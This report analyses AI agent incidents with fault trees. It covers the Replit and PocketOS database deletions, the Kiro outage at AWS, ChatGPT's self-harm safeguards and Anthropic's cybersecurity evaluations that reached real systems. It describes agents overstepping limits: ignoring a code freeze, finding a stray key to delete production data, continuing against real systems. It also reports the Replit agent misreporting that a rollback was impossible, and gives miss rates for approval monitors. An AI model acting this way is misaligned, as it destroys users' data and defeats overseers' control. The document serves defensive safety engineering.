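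A wrongful block matters less when the agent can try another approach. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Retries also give a dangerous command more chances to get through, so the agent has to stop after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the database example, there was a 9.6% chance that at least one of five independent attempts would get past the better filter. A limit of three attempts would lower that to 5.9%.

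### What the check receives

Changing the threshold can't help with a danger that doesn't appear in the check's input. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for rebuilding software. The project's own files determine what the command does, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A check that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

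To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They had one language model approve or block the agent's commands, varying the information it received.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| the command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
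| the full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| the full dialogue and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| the full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the last row, their system, Caper, ran each command in an isolated environment, reported what changed, and undid the changes if the model blocked the command. Observing the effects reduced both harm and false alarms, whereas more text and better predictions reduced only harm. When the model saw only the command and its observed effects, harm fell to 1.0% with no false alarms.

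Wu and colleagues conclude that checks based on text "fail for lack of visibility, not for lack of strictness". On a second benchmark, with more varied dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks under five such checks, compared with 19.7% with no check and 6.7% with Caper. Caper is the researchers' own system, each task was run only once, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper.

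Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside its isolated environment, so it blocks network access. Since the deleted database was presumably on another server, Caper could report only that the command tried to connect. That might well be enough, because an agent working on a test database has no reason to contact the production server.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

A check on a chatbot has to judge messages whose meaning can depend on something the person wrote much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, describes safeguards that became less reliable in long conversations about self-harm.

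ChatGPT had two relevant layers of protection. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people to help, such as a crisis line. Classifiers then blocked answers that went against this training. According to OpenAI, parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew, so the model might refer someone to a crisis line at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The classifiers had also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

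The following fault tree is a reconstruction from OpenAI's public accounts, and it describes a type of failure rather than a particular incident:

```
U   person at risk gets an unsafe answer and no referral to help
└── AND
    ├── R   person is at risk of self-harm
    ├── OR  model gives an unsafe answer and no referral
    │   ├── W   trained safeguard weakens as the conversation grows
    │   └── S   model does not connect signs spread over many messages
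    └── K   classifier does not block the answer
```

In W, the safeguard stops working after the model has recognised the risk, whereas in S it may never start, because no single message looks alarming. S could also be a common cause of failure, because the classifier will miss the same scattered signs if it receives only the latest answer or a few recent messages.

OpenAI's changes affected different parts of this tree. It adjusted the classifiers' thresholds, which addresses K. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that parental controls would follow. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that this routing was temporary and happened message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025)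 reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. This update addresses W and S because it changed the model itself, whereas the router and the classifiers are checks outside the model.

The main test of the update in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, which OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. An automatic grader compared the answers with OpenAI's written description of the desired behaviour. The new model complied in 91% of cases and the previous version of GPT-5 in 77%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 60%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of 630 answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

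OpenAI also tested long conversations, using a new set of test cases based on real situations and again chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The two sets differ, so the higher score doesn't mean that long conversations are now safer than short ones.

OpenAI tested its own product, using a standard it wrote, conversations it chose and its own automatic grader. The clinicians it recruited agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so another reasonable standard could have given a different score. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because the test cases were deliberately hard. The more serious gap for a fault tree is the lack of a miss rate for the classifiers. The tests measured only the model's answers, so K has no number, and nobody can calculate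 from these results how often the whole chain fails.

Measuring such a rate is difficult because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. A detector that caught all 500 but had a 0.5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 5,000 other messages, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to a more careful answer or an unneeded mention of a helpline, so a threshold that would be far too strict for a coding agent could be right here.

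The latest figures, which concern S most directly, come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). OpenAI trained the model to connect warning signs within a conversation and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. When the signs were in separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

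OpenAI didn't report the starting points for these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It can't mean a 50% rise from the 95% reported in October, so either the new tests were much harder or the figure measures something else, such as a fall in failures. OpenAI checked for one unwanted effect and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

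### Figures for checks on agents' actions

Companies have published more complete figures for checks on coding agents. Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which the agent, while trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. A miss rate of 17% means the check missed about nine of these actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

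*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which made the user's aim clear but not its limits. Of the 253 actions judged, the system let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the classifier, since Claude Code automatically allows some types, such as edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions that should have reached it, the system still let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

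Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the classifier missed 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, so it missed 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample from OpenAI. The remaining 0.9% is a rough guide to false alarms, but some of those denials may have been correct.

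| Check | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tested by Anthropic | 52 from real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, tested by Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | not given |
| Claude Code, tested by Ji and colleagues | from ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Code, tested by Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not given |
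| Auto-review, tested by Trębacz and colleagues | synthetic oversteps | 9.7% | at most about 0.9% |

Ambiguous requests help explain why the figures for Claude Code range from 5.7% to 81.0%. They test how well the classifier judges the extent of a user's consent, which Anthropic had already found it did badly. An analyst should therefore estimate F from actions like the one in the incident. The 11% figure for clearly dangerous commands is probably too optimistic for the deleted database, because the agent may have mistaken one database for another.

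The classifier improved against Apollo's attacks mainly because it was given more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra strictness.

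These rates apply only to actions that the check examines. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions went to Auto-review, and the rest ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the reviewer is no substitute for good sandbox design. A better reviewer won't prevent damage that the agent can do without asking to leave the sandbox.

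### When a guardrail is the wrong fix

Before tightening a guardrail, the company should ask whether the system needed access to what the guardrail protects. If it didn't, removing the access is usually better, because a check that has to detect danger will sometimes miss it and sometimes raise false alarms.

The coding agent was granted a production credential in 20% of its tasks but needed one in only 5%. If the company granted credentials only for the tasks that needed them, C would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 and P(T) from 0.00012 to about 0.000049. That would prevent almost 60% of deletions without blocking any harmless commands, provided the agent didn't find credentials elsewhere more often.

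Security companies make a similar argument, though they have products to sell. IT Brew's *Agentic AI* quotes Arnav Garg of Rubrik, who wrote about incidents including one in which an agent erased an entire environment. He argued that even the best conversational guardrails would not have helped, because the failures were in the tools, configuration and network path. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company supplements its reviewer with network rules that let the agent reach expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

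The test has a different result for ChatGPT, which can't help someone in distress without being able to talk about distress. Removing that ability would also remove the help, so better training and better checks are reasonable repairs. The same is true of the 5% of coding tasks that need the production database. The filter is still useful for those tasks, but it doesn't have to cover the other 95%.

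## Narrowing what the system can reach or do

Removing access prevents a repeat only if the agent actually loses the access. People use the word "scope" for three things that can differ:

- Declared scope is what the instructions say the agent may use or do.
- Granted scope is what somebody has deliberately given it permission to use.
- Reachable scope is what it can in fact get at by any route, including forgotten credentials, open network connections and other systems that will act on its behalf.

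In the running example, the agent's task was to delete a test database, so its declared scope did not include production. Its granted scope includes production in 20% of tasks, and its reachable scope in 24%, because of credentials left in the workspace. If the company withdraws the granted credential, its list of permissions will show no agent with access to production, but agents will still be able to reach it in 5% of tasks through the leftover credentials.

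A basic event disappears from the tree only when reachable scope shrinks. A change to declared scope, such as adding "stay out of production" to the prompt, can make event A (the destructive command) less likely but can't remove it. Withdrawing a grant removes event C (the granted credential) if the key itself stops working. If an administrator takes the key off the agent's list of permissions but leaves it valid, and there is a copy in the workspace, the agent can still reach a working key, so L replaces C in the tree.

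A group of agents can also reach more than any one agent's permissions allow. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread across a company's agents may combine. For example, a coding agent without a production credential might ask a deployment agent that has one to make a change there. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could approve both without noticing this.

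### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs, when the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do this, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

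The following tree is a reconstruction from public accounts:

```
S   SaaStr without its live data
└── AND
    ├── D   live data deleted during the code freeze
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── P   agent runs a destructive command
    │       │   └── AND
    │       │       ├── P1  something prompts a change to the data
    │       │       └── P2  agent does not keep to the freeze
    │       ├── Q   agent's workspace can write to live data
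    │       └── N   nothing outside the model blocks the command
    └── V   nobody restores the data at once
```

The evidence for P1 is weak. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but this seems to come from the agent's own explanation afterwards.

The freeze was text that the model read, so it appears only in P2. All eleven warnings depended on the same model following instructions, so repeating them probably added little. SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit. Lemkin tried another freeze two days after reporting the deletion, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds of his posting about the problem. A freeze that made the database read-only for the agent would have removed Q even if the agent ignored every warning.

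Q was true because Replit apps then used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr had never imagined this, so Lemkin unknowingly gave the agent access to live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, which Fortune (2025) reported. They belong to different branches:

| Change | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Q | removes the agent's route to live data |
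| Easier restoration | V | shortens the outage, but leaves a deletion as likely |
| Planning-only mode | P | prevents changes while the mode is on, if software enforces it |

Separation is the most important of these controls because it works while the agent is building and doesn't depend on what the agent has understood. With it, the agent could have broken the freeze and destroyed only test data. In *Artificial intelligence*, heise online reported that Replit had already begun to introduce separation when Masad responded, so the company apparently knew about the weakness before it could protect every customer.

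Replit's *Plan mode* describes a way to discuss a project with the agent without modifying its code or data. If the software removes the agent's tools for making changes, the mode limits what the agent can reach while it is on. If the software only tells the model not to make changes, the mode is just an instruction, like the code freeze. SaaStr doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze, and Lemkin could not have kept building while using it.

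The restoration branch had an unusual cause, the agent's false claim to Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the feature. According to Replit, a rollback today leaves databases unchanged by default, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure. An owner who loses live data and uses the ordinary rollback will therefore get the old code back without the data.

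Replit now says that its agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a table from the development database, publishing the app removes that table from production too, though Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for approval. Another route existed under an older system, where copying an app also copied its database connection, so the two apps shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

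Separation also made some work harder. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called it "a little annoying" for an app under very active development. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would make Q true again.

### The leftover key at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single request to Railway,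 the company that hosted the database, which deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the agent had found the key on the user's machine and that the key gave access to everything in the account. In the running example's terms, the PocketOS deletion went through L, even though L is the smaller branch, involved in only 21% of the example's deletions.

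Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. He argues that Railway's keys could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious. A key limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it probably couldn't have changed the domains, which presumably belonged to the live service. A key limited to production could have changed them, but might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane needed a key that could only change domains, and none of the three kinds that Abdelwahab describes is limited in that way.

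The main repair was to the deletion process. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through its programming interface would take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. These changes make permanent loss much less likely, but they don't remove L, because a key in a forgotten file works until somebody cancels it. Railway did recover PocketOS's data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but by then Crane's customers had spent a Saturday without booking records for the people arriving to collect cars.

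Railway's support forum already contained a warning. In the thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer way to connect agents to Railway, with short-lived keys, access only to chosen projects, and a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way can still search the disk for an old key, which is how PocketOS's agent got past Railway's existing protections, so his claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The connection narrows the access the company grants, but someone still has to remove the old keys.

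### A simulation with an internet connection

In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, the agents went beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the instructions misstated what the model could reach.

Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises that asked them to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, the models did have internet access. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, models gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations.

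This tree is again a reconstruction:

```
E   model gains access to a real organisation's systems
└── AND
    ├── I   test environment has a route to the internet
    ├── M   model treats a real system as a target
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── M1  it takes the system for part of the simulation
    │       └── M2  it recognises the system as real but continues
    └── O   nobody notices in time to stop it
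```

The false statement about the internet was one of the conditions behind M1. A model told that it can't reach anything outside the simulation has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The declared scope therefore did more harm here than the ignored freeze at Replit, which only failed to prevent harm. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in and out of scope.

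That may be true, but a better prompt would have left I in place. The models also responded differently to evidence that a system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the system might be real but wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. With no route to the internet, the outside organisations would have been unaffected by any of these differences.

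Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. As with the disruption at AWS, both causes were necessary, but the tree does support repairing the network first, because an engineer can check I directly. The harm occurred in about one reviewed run in 23,500, so someone who watched a few hundred runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Trying to connect to the internet from each test machine could have revealed the error before the first run. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

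Anthropic first stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The pause ruled out every path in the tree while it lasted, but it also meant losing information about what unreleased models can do. For the longer term, Anthropic promised to secure every part of the evaluation process, watch transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. Watching transcripts addresses O, and the vendor checks address I if they include the network. Closing the network would make some tests less realistic.

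### Forms of narrowing and what they cost

For the running example, the common ways of narrowing scope would work as follows:

| Form of narrowing | What it removes | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | A, if no remaining tool can delete a database | legitimate clean-up of old databases |
| Read-only access | C, as a credential that can delete | updates and corrections to live data |
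| Separate test and production environments | C and L, if no production key is on the test side | tests on live data and quick repairs |
| Short-lived credentials | L, once the key has expired | tasks that outlast the key |
| Allow-list of network destinations | the connection to production, which C and L both need | use of any service that nobody listed |
| Cap on spending or number of actions | usually nothing | long or expensive tasks |
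| Withdrawal of the whole use | every route to T | all maintenance by the agent |

Taking away a deletion tool achieves little if the agent can still run arbitrary commands. PocketOS's agent needed only a key and a general command for sending web requests. Access that allows updates but not deletions has a similar gap, because an agent can overwrite every record with blanks. The company would see this problem in its fault tree only if it widened the top event from "deleted" to "deleted or overwritten".

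Granting production access only to the tasks that need it lowers P(T) to about 0.000049, and adding short-lived credentials lowers it further. If nine in ten of the keys left in workspaces have expired by the time an agent finds them, L falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and P(T) falls to 0.000027.

For tasks that don't involve production, an allow-list is stronger than either credential change because it sits above the OR gate and works whichever key the agent has. The list also has to cover indirect connections, such as a deployment service that passes commands on.

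Caps mostly limit harm that builds up over many actions. Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra Replit charges in three and a half days, which a spending cap would have limited. A cap would not have protected his database if a single command was enough to delete it, as it was at PocketOS.

### Why least privilege is rare

Most of these measures follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for permissions based on a person's role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time. The paper argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however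 capable it becomes, which is correct as long as the agent cannot get a copy of the credential elsewhere.

The software can also misread the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended. If the user asks the agent to "remove the old database", the same ambiguity might lead the permission software to issue a production credential and the agent to delete the wrong database. The paper recommends limiting which tools the agent sees, which objects it may use them on, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. In the database example, the limit on objects matters most, because the agent could keep its deletion tool but use it only on the database that the user selected. The paper also recommends that researchers measure the drawbacks of such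 systems, including wrongful denials, delays and the burden on users.

Agents don't reliably choose the narrower option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that models do this more often after a temporary failure, which resembles what happened at PocketOS. Offering a safe tool next to a powerful one therefore doesn't narrow what the agent can reach.

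Many products don't yet give companies fine enough controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds only limited privilege management in current agents, such as IronClaw's four coarse permissions. It points to ordinary operating systems, where a user can get higher privileges for one task without keeping them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent's scope change as its task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. With such controls, an agent that needed a production credential for one step of a task would lose it soon afterwards and have to stop and ask before using it again.

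## Adding a human checkpoint

An agent that loses its privileges after each step has to ask a person to get them back. This request is an oversight checkpoint, because the work stops until the person approves it. Monitoring lets the work continue while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong, and review takes place after the work is finished. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

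The timing of a human check matters most when harm happens quickly. At PocketOS, one request deleted the storage volume, so a person watching would have had no time to react. A review afterwards could only have made another deletion less likely. Monitoring is more useful when harm builds up slowly, as when an agent overwrites customer records one at a time.

Software also has to enforce the checkpoint. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was not a checkpoint because nothing outside the model made the agent wait.

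### How a checkpoint fails

In the running example, event H (no person stops the command) has a probability of 0.5. If the person's role is to approve commands at a checkpoint, H can happen in four ways:

```
H   no person stops the command                              0.50
└── OR
    ├── H1  no request reaches a reviewer                    0.30
    ├── H2  request does not show that it is production      0.10
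    ├── H3  reviewer has the information but approves        0.20
    └── H4  command runs although the reviewer refused       0.01
```

These figures are invented too. Each is the chance of that failure if none of the failures above it happened, and H2 assumes that a reviewer who can't tell which database the command affects will approve it. The chance that somebody stops the command is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.5.

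| Branch | Possible reason | Repair | H without this branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | user switched the prompts off | lock the setting for dangerous types of action | 0.29 |
| H2 | prompt shows only the command's text | show the target and the effects | 0.45 |
| H3 | haste, habit or trust in the agent | fewer requests, or an independent second reviewer | 0.38 |
| H4 | agent has another way to run the command | withhold the credential until somebody approves | 0.50 |

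Training reviewers addresses only H3. If reviewers never misjudged a command, H would still be 0.38, and if they also saw every request, H would be 0.11. The earlier estimate for wider review assumed 0.1, so the company would have to fix at least three of these branches to reach that value.

Some evidence suggests that H1 and H2 are common in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without approval prompts, so better judgement by the user would not have helped. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and some reports involved both problems. These are counts of published complaints, so they can't replace the probabilities in the tree.

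Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. About 43% of active command-line users have written rules that allow, for example, every Python command. A Python script can delete a database as easily as a shell command can, so such a rule is broader than it may look.

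Requiring approval more often, the obvious repair for H1, can backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the habit of always allowing actions to prompts that are too frequent and uninformative, so if a company adds prompts without locking the setting, more of its engineers may switch them off. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs direct testing like any other, because workload, missing information and badly placed approval gates can weaken it.

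### Human error probabilities

Engineers have estimated the probability of events like H3 for decades. The first widely used method was THERP, the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst divides a job into steps and lists the errors a person could make at each. The analyst then assigns each error a human error probability, the share of attempts in which people make it, based on a database, a simulation, accident records or expert judgement. The analyst adjusts this probability for working conditions and the chance that somebody corrects the error in time, then enters the result in the fault tree like a valve's failure rate.

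THERP doesn't assume that a second check is independent of the first. If the second person would miss an error with probability p when working alone, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses the matching formula. The table applies them to two reviewers who would each wrongly approve the destructive command 20% of the time (p = 0.2):

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer also approves | With p = 0.2 | H3 with both reviewers | H |
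|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In one nuclear example, a maintainer has a 0.003 probability of connecting emergency ventilation equipment wrongly. The analysts gave a second maintainer a 0.5 chance of missing the mistake, based on the formula for high dependence. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a command is probably about as dependent on the first person's judgment. At that level of dependence, adding a second reviewer lowers H only from 0.50 to 0.45. Even a fully independent reviewer would lower it only to 0.40, because two people who read the same request are missing the same information, and neither sees a request that the agent never sends.

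Analysts using THERP can arrive at very different figures for the same task, and the method treats a person much like a machine part, without accounting for why errors occur. Error rates from nuclear plants also may not apply to somebody approving shell commands, so the company would need to measure its own reviewers' error rates.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day, one of which is harmful. Spending two minutes on each would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the reviewer will probably glance at most of them and approve nearly all.

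A reviewer who approves 97% of 200 daily requests refuses six. If those are the six most alarming requests, the harmful one may be among them every time. If the reviewer refuses at random, it will be among them only 3% of the time. The approval rate is the same in both cases, and a perfect reviewer, who refuses only the harmful request, would have a higher rate of 99.5%.

This makes the published approval rates hard to interpret. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and later put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but most of those commands were probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is a better clue. They evidently do push back on some kinds of request, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

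Measuring H3 requires planting harmful requests and counting how many get through. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

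A rough calculation applies these rates to the 200 requests, with 17% for the first 50 and 5% for the rest:

(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.08

The reviewer would catch the harmful request about one day in 12. Four reviewers with 50 requests each would catch it about one day in six, which is still hardly adequate. The company could also let software approve 180 routine requests and leave a person 20 to read properly. That helps only if the harmful request is among the 20. Otherwise, the failure just moves from H3 to H1.

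The same test shows that a person might add little behind an automatic check. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They had not seen the classifier's verdicts, so trust in it can't explain why they missed most of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making its classifier the default, and the testers were not risking their own codebases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight more broadly for using artificial checking tasks, which can affect the results a lot. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fit their work,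 and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. An engineer guarding the company's own production database may therefore do considerably better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily improve decisions. In it, 113 people without a software background worked through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group.

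Most of the rule-writers hadn't really decided anything in advance, since 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. Judging by the figures, the rule-writers blocked roughly 40% of the overreach, and the people approving every action blocked roughly 60%. Both rates are far above that of Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because more than a third of the actions were overreach. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in 200 has much less reason to stay alert.

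Warning people about the danger may not help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually, but the result doesn't support awareness training as a repair for H3.

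The design of the prompt is a more promising target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Similarly, accepting many approval prompts takes one click, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. A prompt that offered a safe alternative, such as "delete the test copy only", would make refusing nearly as easy.

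### The Kiro interruption at AWS

The AWS disruption in Oso's register took place in mid-December 2025, when AWS's cost-analysis service, Cost Explorer, went down in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported this on February 20, 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to delete and rebuild the environment.

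Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The two accounts fit into one tree, which is a reconstruction from the public statements:

```
K   Cost Explorer interrupted
└── AND
    ├── K1  agent deletes the environment to recreate it    press account
    ├── K2  engineer's role permits the deletion            Amazon's account
    ├── K3  engineer does not stop the agent                press account
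    └── K4  no second person has to approve the change      press account
```

Amazon has a reasonable argument for emphasizing K2. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In the fault tree, K1 is one input of an OR gate that also includes an engineer typing the wrong command, so repairing K2 and K4 would cover more routes than repairing the agent. That is a good reason to choose those repairs, but it doesn't rule out the agent's action as a cause.

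The status of K3 is unclear. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users can configure which actions it may take. Either somebody had changed that setting (equivalent to H1), or the engineer approved the deletion (H2 or H3). A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". This fits a changed setting better, but the remark was anonymous and covered two outages, so it doesn't establish what happened in this one. The number of outages is also in dispute, since an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event took place elsewhere within Amazon.

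Amazon's main announced repair is also ambiguous. The company introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" but, as The Stack notes, didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague has to approve each change, the rule repairs K4. But if a colleague approves only the access, the rule mainly affects K2, and an agent with legitimate access could still delete the environment later without anyone else seeing the command.

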